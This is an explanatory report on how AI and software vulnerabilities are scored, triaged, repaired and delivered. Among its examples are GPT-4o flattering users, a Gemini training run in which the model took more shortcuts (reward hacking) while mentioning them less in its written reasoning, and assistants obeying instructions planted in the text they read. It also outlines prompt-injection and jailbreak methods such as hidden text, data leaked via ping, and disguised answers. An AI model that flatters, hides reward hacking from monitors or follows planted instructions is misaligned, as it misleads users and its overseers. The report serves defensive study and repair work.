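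Extending CVSS looks like the better choice for prompt injection, because the harm is usually leaked data or unauthorised commands, which CVSS already covers. Scorers mainly need rules for a few recurring questions, such as whether asking an assistant an ordinary question counts as user interaction. They could also state how many of 100 attempts succeeded, which is more informative than a rating of "low" or "high."

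Jailbreaks need a separate scale because their harm falls outside what CVSS measures. The new scale could include how serious the harm would be, how reliably the jailbreak works, and how much it adds to what attackers can already do. A jailbreak that only finds Log4Shell, which is already publicly known, would score low on the last measure. It would be sensible to have several people score the same jailbreaks independently before any vendor ties rewards or time limits to the scores.

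## Staff, triage and who owns the fix

A high severity score moves a report up the queue, but someone still has to be free to work on it. A team that receives 30 valid reports a week and closes 20 builds up a backlog of 520 in a year. A new report at the end of that queue waits about 26 weeks (520/20). If the team takes severe reports first and 20 of each week's 30 are severe, it fixes those promptly and never gets to the other 10.

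False reports take time from the people who check and repair valid ones. Suppose a team has 100 working hours a week and receives 30 valid reports, each of which takes two hours to check and three to repair. If 20 false reports also arrive each week, checking them takes 40 hours, and the team can close only 12 valid ones. The backlog then grows by 18 a week, and a valid report that arrives after a year waits 78 weeks, compared with 26 if there were no false reports.

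Real teams can have worse ratios. In *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, Daubois (2026) writes that the security team of PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, published 15 vulnerabilities between 1 July and mid-October. It also closed 106 reports in that period that weren't vulnerabilities, duplicated others or didn't reproduce. Ruling out a crash that doesn't reproduce takes the team as long as confirming a real bug.

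The number of reports has also risen sharply, largely because AI tools have made flaws easier to find. The data-transfer program curl has billions of installations and a security team of seven. The team was getting three or four reports a week when Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). By May 2026 it was getting more than one a day, according to his *The pressure* (2026), and for several days that October it got about ten a day, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. Reports to the Linux kernel's security list rose from two or three a week to between five and ten a day in about two years, according to the developer Willy Tarreau, quoted in Willison (2026). Most of the kernel reports are correct, so better filtering wouldn't remove them.

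These reports all concern ordinary software. The same arithmetic applies to AI vendors, though checking a report about a model can take longer. To be 95% sure that a jailbreak works less than one time in twenty, an analyst has to see 59 attempts fail in a row. A script can run the attempts, but a person still has to decide what counts as a failure.

### Anthropic's open-source reports

The largest current test of this bottleneck is Anthropic's search for open-source vulnerabilities under Project Glasswing and related work. These are software flaws found by AI, not flaws in AI models. Six outside security firms reproduce some of the findings and write reports for the maintainers. Anthropic sends others directly, without that check, sometimes because maintainers ask for them. Anthropic (2026) gives these counts for 2 November 2026:

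| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported directly | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about 12% of what they received. But most findings hadn't reached a maintainer. At least 28,000 candidates hadn't been through outside review either, and Anthropic calls human triage the rate-limiting step. Findings wait first for review at Anthropic and then for a patch from maintainers, so adding reviewers at Anthropic would lengthen the maintainers' queue.

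Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, that maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity bugs it had reported. The company said the number was low because most reports were still recent, it was probably missing some patches, and maintainers were overloaded. Counting reports that maintainers had only just received makes them look slower than they are.

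The May update implies that Anthropic had sent roughly 1,480 reports by then, including 1,129 that nobody had vetted and about 355 vetted ones of high or critical severity. By 2 November all of these were more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches were for reports in this group, maintainers would have patched only about 42% of it.

That estimate could be too low. Some maintainers repair a flaw without publishing an advisory, and Anthropic, which uses Claude to look for such patches, will miss some. Some reports also never needed a patch. The direct reports may include false positives, and even the firms' 94% confirmation rate includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Still, if maintainers had patched half of all 5,087 reports, Anthropic would have missed about 1,900 patches, three times as many as it found.

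The records are inconsistent. When Garrity checked them in September, the dashboard listed 421 patches, but the detailed ledger listed 202 fixed findings. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In November, Anthropic lowered its count of reports after discovering that many duplicated its other findings (*About this dashboard*, 2026). The lower count raises the patched share without any new repairs, so comparing months is a poor way to tell whether maintainers are catching up.

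Anthropic also said in May that a high- or critical-severity bug takes two weeks to patch on average. With 455 of the 530 still open, that average can only cover the bugs that were fixed quickly, as was true of Vendor A's average.

### Companies that repair their own code

Companies that used the same kind of tool on their own software reported much faster repairs. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single Firefox release while testing Claude Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for scanning and repairing a company's code, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic says these repairs were faster largely because the companies were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure.

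The gap is probably real, but neither figure shows its size. Anthropic doesn't say how many vulnerabilities the Claude Security customers found but didn't fix, or how serious the 2,100 were, and it has a commercial interest in the results. The effects of ownership and staff are also hard to separate, because a company usually has both. Mozilla, for example, can decide what goes into Firefox and pays engineers to write it. Firefox is also open source, so publishing the code evidently doesn't prevent fast repair.

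PHP's developers owned the code and still took about two years to fix a flaw in it. In 2024 one of them noticed that PHP could corrupt its own memory if a request hit the memory limit at the wrong moment. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes what followed as "a structural failure." The security team developed several repairs, but each could break existing programs, give attackers a new way to crash servers, or force changes on many outside extensions. The team worked by consensus and struggled to choose one. Few developers knew that part of the code well, they had other work, and nobody had shown a practical attack, so the repair stalled and restarted for months.

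On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported that an attacker could use the flaw to run code on a server. The Foundation made the repair its top priority and funded several people to work on it full time. PHP released a fix 71 days later. Besides the new money, there was now a demonstrated attack, which makes an imperfect repair much easier to accept. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the October fix was incomplete and a November release had to correct it.

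Paid engineers can evidently repair a lot of code they don't own. Red Hat, which sells supported open-source software, has the staff to fix vulnerabilities but often doesn't own the affected code. Its Lightwell project had cleared 400 vulnerabilities from Java libraries by October without waiting for the libraries' maintainers, according to Rudra (2026), in *Red Hat's Lightwell Doesn't Wait for Upstream Maintainers to Act*.

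These cases suggest that staff matters more for routine bugs, where any competent engineer can see what the repair should be, and that ownership matters more when every repair has drawbacks for users, because somebody needs the authority to impose them. PHP's security team has since begun moving to majority decisions, which costs much less than hiring. The published figures aren't enough to measure how much each factor matters. That would require comparing similar bugs in projects with the same decision rules but different numbers of paid staff.

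### Who owns a report inside an AI company

AI vendors look more like Mozilla than like curl, because they own their products and employ the people who could repair them. Yet Cognition and Windsurf left serious reports unanswered for months, so one team inside the company also has to be responsible for each report.

Companies often start by separating security from model behaviour, as OpenAI does with its two reporting forms. OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other "AI model safety vulnerabilities" from its policy on assigning CVE identifiers. The division makes sense for simple cases, because a security engineer is the right person to look at a leaking database but has no special skill in judging whether a chatbot's medical advice is dangerous.

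Prompt injection is hard to assign to a team because it is both a safety problem and a security problem. In a flaw like EchoLeak, the model misbehaves and leaks the customer's confidential data. A safety reviewer looking for harmful content would see only a web link, while a security engineer would recognise the leak but couldn't retrain the model.

The repair can be just as hard to assign. For the Claude Code flaw, the people responsible for the agent could take `ping` off the list of harmless commands. The response to the Fable 5 jailbreak was a new classifier, which is more likely to be a job for a safety team. Invisible text is harder to assign because the researchers who train the model could teach it to ignore such text, but every product team could also filter the text out before the model sees it. Each group can reasonably leave the fix to the other, since training deals with the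 cause and a filter is quicker. If both wait, the report stays open even though nobody has rejected it.

The Linux kernel has a partial answer to this problem. Tarreau (2026) changed its instructions in May so that most reports go straight to the maintainers of the affected code. The central security team still receives reports from newcomers and reports with few recipients, so that messages don't get lost. This works because each part of the kernel's code has named maintainers. A learned behaviour isn't in any particular file, so an AI company would have to name owners for kinds of behaviour, such as obeying hidden text. It could also let the product team ship a filter at once while keeping the report open and assigned to the model team. Otherwise the company closes the report when the filter ships, and the next product built on the model has the same flaw.

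### What relieves the queue

Sending a repair along with the report can save maintainers time. OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme pays for security engineers who use AI models to find and repair flaws in open-source projects. Trail of Bits, whose staff did much of the work, reports in *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) that the engineers submitted 64 proposed code changes and 51 bug reports to 19 projects in the first week. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), OpenAI said that the first sprint led to dozens of merged patches and that an engineer reviews every finding before a maintainer sees it.

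Maintainers must still check that a suggested patch is valid and doesn't break anything else (Górny, 2026, *The next circle of security hell*). Suppose the team with 100 hours can check a suggested patch in one hour instead of writing its own in three. If all the patches are good, the team closes 20 valid reports a week instead of 12. If only a third are good, it gains nothing, because it wastes as much time on the bad patches as it saves on the good ones. If fewer than a third are good, the suggestions slow the team down. curl has already limited each contributor to two open proposals after a steep rise in AI-assisted changes. Stenberg suspects that some contributors don't understand the AI-assisted changes they submit.

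This help is also less useful for AI weaknesses, because outsiders can submit a patch for an open-source agent but can't retrain Google's Gemini.

Automated triage should carry over better. PHP's team uses Daybreak Red, an OpenAI service for approved defenders, to test whether a reported attack works and to group reports with the same cause. A person still makes every decision and writes or reviews every patch. Grouping looks especially useful now that many people run similar tools on the same code. Anthropic could have spared maintainers some work by catching its own duplicates sooner. The PHP team still has a backlog and gives no before-and-after figures, so the time saved is unknown. An AI vendor could have software rerun a reported jailbreak on each version of its model. But a model that reads the reports could obey instructions planted in them, as nnU-Net's assistant did.

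Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they need more time to design patches. Anthropic says it now considers both a flaw's severity and the maintainer's existing load when it makes contact. With pacing, finders report the worst flaws first and maintainers spend less time sorting reports. However, pacing doesn't increase the number of repairs, and others can still discover a flaw while the finder waits to report it. It also works only if finders cooperate, and a project that gets ten reports a day from different people has no single finder to negotiate with.

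Hiring is the most direct way to increase capacity. The PHP Foundation took on Alexandre Daubois in July to handle security reports. In September it added Daniel Scherzer to work on bugs that aren't vulnerabilities but would otherwise take up the security team's time (Barron, 2026, *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team*). A grant funds Scherzer's post for only a short period. Stenberg has asked the companies that depend on curl to fund more developers, but he doesn't expect much to change. New staff can't immediately replace the few people who understand a project's most delicate code, so extra funding probably helps clear simple reports sooner than hard ones.

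Some projects have stopped handling most reports privately. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to file low- and medium-severity flaws in public. Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) reports that more than 90% of submissions in recent years fell below high severity, and argues that public filing lets outsiders help assess the reports and write the advisories. The Linux kernel now also handles AI-found bugs in public, without an embargo, according to Rudra's *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (2026).

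Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead security for the Go programming language, is doubtful about such help. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), he argues that the scarce skill is judging which reports are real, and that outsiders can't help much with this unless maintainers already trust them, because maintainers would have to check a stranger's opinion too. Valsorda agrees that secrecy is less useful than it was, since attackers can run the same models. Handling reports in public is therefore easier to justify as a way to avoid the work of keeping secrets than as a source of free labour.

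OpenAI published a five-stage plan in October 2026 for critical flaws in widely used software, based on the response to the PHP flaws. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes the stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, build a fix and use AI models to look for ways around it.
2. Selected organisations, such as software distributors and hosting companies, get early notice so they can prepare.
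3. Government agencies join the response.
4. Maintainers tell a wider circle of distributors and operators once the fix and the publication plan are settled.
5. After release, the responders publish guidance and help operators to install the fix.

Only the first stage adds people to work on the repair. The others may protect users, but they give maintainers more to coordinate, because maintainers decide who gets early notice. Early notice can also backfire. The PHP Foundation says Chainguard, a distributor with advance access to the patch, published software containing it before the official release. Chainguard didn't respond to questions about this, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026).

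The plan also does nothing for the minor flaws that make up most of a queue like curl's. In AI, it would suit a serious bug in a framework that many products use, where one group of maintainers can release one patch. A jailbreak that works on several companies' models has no such group, so each company would have to find its own fix.

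## Why a model's behaviour is hard to repair

Even when a vendor accepts a report, rates it as serious and assigns it to a capable team, the team may not know how to remove the flaw. A behaviour learned in training has no faulty line of code to correct. A language model's answers come from billions of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts to make some responses more likely than others. Engineers can rarely identify the parameters behind one unwanted behaviour, and changing them would affect many other answers too.

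In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains such a model by having it write responses, scoring them with several reward signals, and making high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked useful alone had together weakened the main signal that limited flattery.

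This can happen without any mistake in the code. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If users' ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest answer scores 7.4 and the flattering one 5.8. If they count for 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.0 to 6.5. The flattering answer overtakes the honest one when users' ratings count for more than about 43%, but an engineer reading the code would see nothing special about that number.

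Repairs are hard to check for the same reason. Nobody can read a change to the parameters and see what else it will do, so engineers have to test the model on many inputs. OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and the users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery, and OpenAI released it.

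Vendors can repair vulnerabilities in six main ways. The times below are rough estimates based on a handful of published cases and on how often vendors release new models.

| Repair | Typical time | What it breaks | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go back to an older version | About a day | Loses the new version's improvements | Only flaws the older version lacks |
| Change the standing instructions | Hours | May alter other answers | Tone and habits, but not determined attackers |
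| Add or update a filter | Days to weeks | Refuses some harmless requests | Similar attacks, but often not new kinds |
| Train the model further | Often months | May change or hide other behaviour | Possibly wide, but hard to predict |
| Retrain on different data | Until a new model is ready | May remove useful knowledge | Could remove an ability, but unproven |
| Remove access to data or tools | Days to about two months | Removes a feature or adds approvals | Any wording, but only one path to harm |

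### Undoing a release

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April and by Sunday had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. The repair was finished about four days after the release.

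OpenAI could move this fast because it ran the model on its own servers and still had an earlier version with more balanced answers. Users' reactions also made the problem obvious, so the company didn't have to wait for a researcher's report. The rollback gave up the better use of memory and fresher data that the update was meant to bring, and it didn't repair the training method. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would also refine its core training techniques to steer the model away from flattery, and it later promised to test for flattery before each release.

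Going back one version would have achieved nothing against invisible text, which Google's models had obeyed since the Bard era.

Changing the standing instructions is even quicker, but they are only text that the model tends to follow. They can make a chatbot less effusive, but they are a poor defence against jailbreaks because a jailbreak is an attempt to make the model ignore its instructions.

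### Teaching a filter from one example

A filter, such as the classifier that Anthropic trained after the Fable 5 jailbreak, checks the main model's inputs or outputs. The vendor can update a filter without changing the main model, so filters are the usual quick repair for jailbreaks.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a filter can learn from very few examples. They used six kinds of jailbreak against three models, including GPT-4o. For each kind, they took one or more successful examples and had another AI model write up to 1,000 variations. They then tried five defences that used this material, such as searching for telltale text patterns or retraining the filter. They tested each defence on new attacks of the same kind and on modified versions it hadn't seen.

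Retraining the filter worked best. After one example of each kind of attack, it cut the success rate by 99.6% for attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% for modified versions. For example, an attack that used to work 60% of the time would then work about 0.2% of the time, or about 4% if the attacker modified it. The filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. Without the variations, the retrained filter still let through about 12% of all attacks, compared with 1.3% with the full set. Text patterns also stopped most attacks of the same kind but did much worse on modified ones.

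"Rapid" refers to the number of examples, since the experiment didn't measure how long a company would take to notice a jailbreak and then retrain, test and release the filter. Peng and colleagues also assumed that the vendor can recognise a successful jailbreak after the event. They point out that attackers who know how the defence works might design attacks around it, and that quick repair is little help if a single answer can cause serious harm.

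### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters trained on artificial examples that an AI model generates from written rules about what to allow and block. The first version, from 2025, added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing exposed. Attackers could scatter a harmful request among harmless material, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked innocent by itself. These attacks also made the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally but 32.3% and 49% under two such attacks. But the wide gap between the two lower scores suggests that somebody could find an attack that harms the answers less.

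Adding more examples wouldn't have been enough, because a filter that checks only the answer can't always identify what a disguised answer means. Anthropic changed the design so that one filter checks the question and answer together. This took more compute, so Anthropic added a less demanding check in front. In the final system, this first check is a linear probe, a simple calculation on the numbers that the main model already produces while writing. The probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger filter.

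Anthropic paid people to try to make each system answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It counted a jailbreak as high-risk if the answers to more than five questions had at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Jailbreaks per million attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (old system = 100) |
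|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, separate filters | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter for question and answer | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheaper filter first | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The reduction in computation is large and clear, but the gain in security is less certain because the final system's jailbreak rate is based on a single jailbreak. At the old system's rate, testers would have expected to find about 3.7 jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The comparison is also less certain because the systems protected different Claude models and the questions changed partway through. All three new designs did better than the old one, though, so a real improvement is likely.

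In an estimated 1,736 hours of work, no attack got the final system to answer all eight questions at half the normal detail. Such an attack may still exist. Paid testers had also failed to find one for the version that runs the cheaper filter first, but experts outside that programme found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

Refusing 0.05% of traffic is about one request in 2,000, which few users would notice. That figure applies to a narrow subject that ordinary users rarely ask about. They ask for help with debugging more often, and Anthropic's filters against hacking sometimes block it.

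### How attacks change over time

A jailbreak filter gets worse if nobody updates it. For *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues collected about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They trained a filter on the first month of this data and left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

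They then retrained the filter every week on new requests, using its own judgements as the labels. With the filter set to wrongly flag one harmless request in 1,000, retraining cut the share of jailbreaks it missed over the whole period from about 4% to 0.3%. Retraining on correct human labels for every new request would have done no better. This worked because popular jailbreaks changed gradually, so each week's attacks resembled those the filter had already been trained on.

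Piet and colleagues also tested the filter on jailbreaks that looked completely different from those in its training data. These were written by two automated methods, and the filter caught only 10% and 14% of the ones that produced harmful answers. A second system caught 51% and 79% of the same attacks by testing a jailbreak's effect, regardless of its wording. When a request led to a harmful answer, this system kept the suspected jailbreak, swapped in ten other harmful questions and checked whether the model answered those too.

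The second system makes more mistakes on ordinary traffic. If one request in 10,000 is a jailbreak, a million requests include about 100 jailbreaks, and a system that wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests raises about 10,000 false alarms. Piet and colleagues therefore suggest using the second system to alert human analysts, who can add new kinds of attack to the first filter's training data.

The experiment may make weekly updates look more effective than they would be today. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks were drawn at random, weighted by users' votes, from only 76 distinct prompts on one website, so many were near-copies. The researchers also assumed that attackers didn't know about the filter. An attacker who uses an AI model to test new wordings against it could force much faster changes than people sharing prompts did in 2023.

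### What patching every 24 hours would achieve

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a vendor could gain from fast repair. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The paper's example involves an imaginary vendor whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The vendor collects new jailbreaks from its filters, the internet and a bounty, adds them to the training data, and updates both the filters and the model every 24 hours.

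Clymer and colleagues assume that the novice needs at least two weeks and can use at most three answers a day. Suppose the whole plan takes 60 answers. If the vendor blocks each jailbreak within a day, each one yields at most three answers, so the novice needs 20 jailbreaks in a row. If the vendor takes 30 days, a single jailbreak yields up to 90 answers, more than the plan requires. Daily repair could therefore protect people even though each patch comes after someone has used the jailbreak.

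Besides daily patches, the argument relies on the vendor testing its safeguards while people use the model. The vendor has a month to respond if the estimated risk is heading above the limit, and it restricts access if it can't improve the safeguards. In one simulation, the risk took three months to cross the limit after the appearance of a jailbreak that defeated everything. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary and their calculation a toy model with very uncertain inputs. They also say it doesn't suit harms a person can cause quickly, with only a few answers.

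Updating a filter daily seems achievable, though Piet and colleagues tested nothing faster than weekly updates. Updating the main model daily would be much harder. OpenAI needed about 24 hours just to restore a version of GPT-4o that it had already tested and released. Patches also have to stop modified versions of a reported attack. If 4% of these still work after an update, as in the example based on Peng and colleagues' results, an attacker may not need to find a new attack.

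### Training the model itself

A vendor can also train the model to handle the problem inputs better, for instance by rewarding it for refusing. The training still applies when people use the model without the vendor's filter, and it may improve the model's behaviour in cases the training examples did not cover. Training is slower, because a change to the model can affect everything it does and needs wide testing. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year before the rollback, or about one every ten weeks. Piet and colleagues write that the safety training of models in use is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks.

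Training can also hide a problem. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and engineers read it to look for misbehaviour such as reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a good score without properly doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any product.

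According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

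If signs of shortcuts rose in line with the number of shortcuts, we estimate that for every 1,000 shortcuts at the start there would be 1,260 by the end. The model took 112 of the original 1,000 silently and discussed 888. By the end, it would take about 459 silently and discuss about 801. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, but discussed ones would have fallen by only a tenth, so most of the 61% drop would come from the model using fewer telltale words. An engineer who counted those words would conclude that the repair had worked.

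This outcome is worse than OpenAI's rollback, even though OpenAI lost an entire update. The rollback restored an older GPT-4o whose behaviour was known from months of use. The penalty produced a new pattern of behaviour and made it harder to see. Google cites the episode as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) explains why any penalty that depends on imperfect detection creates this risk. Suppose a model gains 10 extra points by breaking a rule and loses 40 if a monitor notices. Breaking the rule raises the model's expected score whenever the monitor catches fewer than one violation in four. Raising the penalty to 100 lowers that threshold to one in ten. But training with such a penalty also rewards the model for avoiding detection, so more training can make it less safe.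 Baum argues that better monitors help but don't remove this incentive. The argument is theoretical and doesn't predict how often a given model will learn to hide violations, but Google's run shows that a model can start hiding them after this kind of training.

Vendors could also try to remove a dangerous ability altogether. They can leave harmful material out of the training data, but this means training a new model. Clymer and colleagues also consider it an open question how well this works, because much dangerous knowledge has harmless uses too. "Unlearning," which tries to erase particular knowledge from a finished model, can be much cheaper, but researchers have shown that current methods are fragile and that people can get around them. Neither method suits prompt injection, which exploits the model's ability to follow instructions in text, because the model needs that ability.

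### Why prompt injection resists a complete fix

Language models read commands and data as one stream of text, which is why David C wrote for the National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. In SQL injection, an older problem, someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this completely with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

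Developers can make prompt injections less likely to succeed by marking which text comes from outsiders, training the model to give more weight to its own instructions, or filtering for planted commands. David C is wary of filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can endlessly reword a command, and advises customers to distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection.

Even a very good filter has trouble stopping an attacker who keeps trying. If it stops 99% of planted instructions and an attacker sends 300 different emails, the chance that at least one gets through is about 95%, assuming each email has an independent 1% chance. Attempts aren't independent in practice, but an attacker who learns from each failure could have an even higher chance of success.

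David C therefore compares a language model to a "confused deputy," a program that has special permissions and can be tricked into using them for somebody who lacks them. Programmers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable" and so prioritises limiting the damage over blocking attacks.

### Closing a path by removing permissions

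An agent can leak a secret only if it can read the secret and has some way to send it out. If the surrounding software blocks either one, the leak fails even when the model follows the planted text. Anthropic's repair of the `ping` flaw in Claude Code and GitHub's removal of images from Copilot Chat both worked this way.

One simple rule is that a model's permissions should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. David C credits this rule to a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. An assistant that opens a stranger's email could then do only what the vendor would let that stranger do, so it could summarise the email but not search the owner's files or forward messages. Ordinary code has to enforce the rule, because an attacker who can get a model to leak a file can also get it to ignore an instruction not to.

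The strict rule makes the assistant less useful. If a customer emails to ask for a copy of last month's invoice, a person would find it and send it, but the assistant has to stop and ask the owner. If a tenth of 200 daily emails need this sort of action, the owner has to approve 20 requests a day and may start approving them without reading them. The vendor could let the assistant send invoices automatically, but only if the surrounding code checks that the invoice belongs to the person asking.

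Researchers are working on designs that keep more of an assistant's usefulness. David C's essay cites a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich as one of the first major publications on preventing prompt injection through design, and a later paper that describes different designs for different uses. The essay gives no figures for how many attacks these designs stop or how many ordinary tasks they prevent. A vendor would need to measure both on its own product, because an assistant that only reads public web pages loses much less usefulness from such restrictions than one that handles a company's mail.

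Removing a permission blocks only the attacks that depend on it. Amazon Q could still leak data through `ping` and `dig` after the repair to `find`. Engineers therefore have to list every way data can leave, including indirect ones such as loading an image. Blocking all actions except a few is safer than blocking only the dangerous ones.

Permissions also can't protect the model's answer. In David C's example of recruiting software, the hidden line in the CV changes the candidate's score without the model using any tools, so taking away its internet access wouldn't help. The employer could have a person read the CVs, but that would lose much of the time the software was supposed to save. David C also recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and attempts to use tools, because attackers usually need several tries and the failed ones can reveal them. If the remaining risk is still too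 high, David C advises that the job may not be a good use for a language model.

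## Getting a finished fix to the people who use the model

A repair protects people only when they are using the repaired version. How long that takes depends mostly on who runs the model.

A vendor that runs the system itself can change it for everyone at once. OpenAI took about a day to return ChatGPT to an older version of GPT-4o, and users didn't have to do anything. If customers run the software themselves, as with a coding agent on a laptop or an AI framework on a company's server, somebody has to install the new version on each machine.

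Fixes are hardest to deliver for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the GPT-4o rollback with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that people download more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. OpenAI has no reliable way to withdraw those copies. It could publish a better version, but developers of open-weight models can't guarantee that users will adopt an update, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

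### How long finished software fixes take to arrive

The best measurements come from open-source software, where outsiders can see when engineers finished a repair and when they released it. Schoen compared three browsers using flaws that Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, reported between 2019 and 2021. The figures are old, but they separate the time taken to write a repair from the time taken to release it. The first period runs from the report until the repair appears in the browser's public code, and the second ends with the release of a version that includes it.

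| Browser | Flaws | Report to public repair | Public repair to release | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 40 | 5.3 days | 24.6 days | 29.9 days |
| Firefox | 8 | 16.6 days | 21.1 days | 37.8 days |
| WebKit (Safari's engine) | 27 | 11.6 days | 61.1 days | 72.7 days |

For Chrome and WebKit, more than 80% of the average delay came after the repair was public. This delay is dangerous because an attacker can read the repair and work out what the flaw was. Firefox's developers hold back security repairs to shorten this period, which protects users but doesn't get the fix to them any sooner.

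AI has made it much cheaper to turn a public repair into an attack. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) gave AI agents public repairs to Linux, whose core is part of Android. The agents built working Android attacks for 17 of 152 candidate flaws. A successful attack took a median of 14.3 hours of agent time and $321 in model costs. Including the failed attempts, each working attack cost about $1,700.

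Shehada and Qian then followed the 17 repairs to Google's Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones. They measured the time from when a repair appeared in Linux to when Google released the first Pixel firmware containing it. The median was 181 days across eight cases, where a case is one flaw on one phone model. Another nine cases were still unrepaired after a median of 154 days. The 181-day median excludes them, so it is probably too low, just as Vendor A's average was too low without its open reports.

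Most of the wait came late in the process. Repairs took a median of only 21.5 days to reach the shared Android kernels that received them. But each phone uses a dated version of the kernel, which gets only selected repairs. For one flaw, a repaired version was available on 1 July 2026, but the Pixel 10 was still on an older version on 15 September. Google had released three firmware versions in between, two of which updated the kernel. Regular updates therefore may not include a particular repair.

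The delay can also be long for software libraries. *CVE Breadcrumbs* (Garcia, Lee and colleagues, 2025) scanned 24,285 Java libraries from the Apache Software Foundation. The median time from a flaw's publication in the National Vulnerability Database to the library's first release without it was 117 days. The paper also reports 99 days for nearly the same measurement, so the evidence only supports an estimate of roughly three to four months. Many of the flaws were in other people's code that the Apache libraries include, so part of this delay comes from being slow to adopt somebody else's fix.

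Such delays add up. If each project takes 30 days to adopt a repair from the project below it, a product three layers up gets the repair after 90 days. Inherited flaws are also far more common than original ones. *The Ripple Effect of Vulnerabilities in Maven Central* (Ul Haq, Wang and Allison, 2025) sampled about 4 million releases from Maven Central, a public collection of Java packages, and found that 1% had a known vulnerability of their own and 46.8% had only inherited ones. Not all inherited vulnerabilities are exploitable, because a program may never use the faulty part of a library.

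The browser, Pixel and Apache figures cover only the time until a fix is released, not the time people then take to install it. They apply reasonably well to AI frameworks, which are ordinary software packages, but not to a model that runs on its vendor's servers.

### Customers who stay on an old model

Even a vendor that runs its own model may not get a fix to everyone. Companies that build products on a model usually name a particular version in their code. A new filter in front of every version protects them immediately, but if the fix is a new model, they aren't protected until they switch to it.

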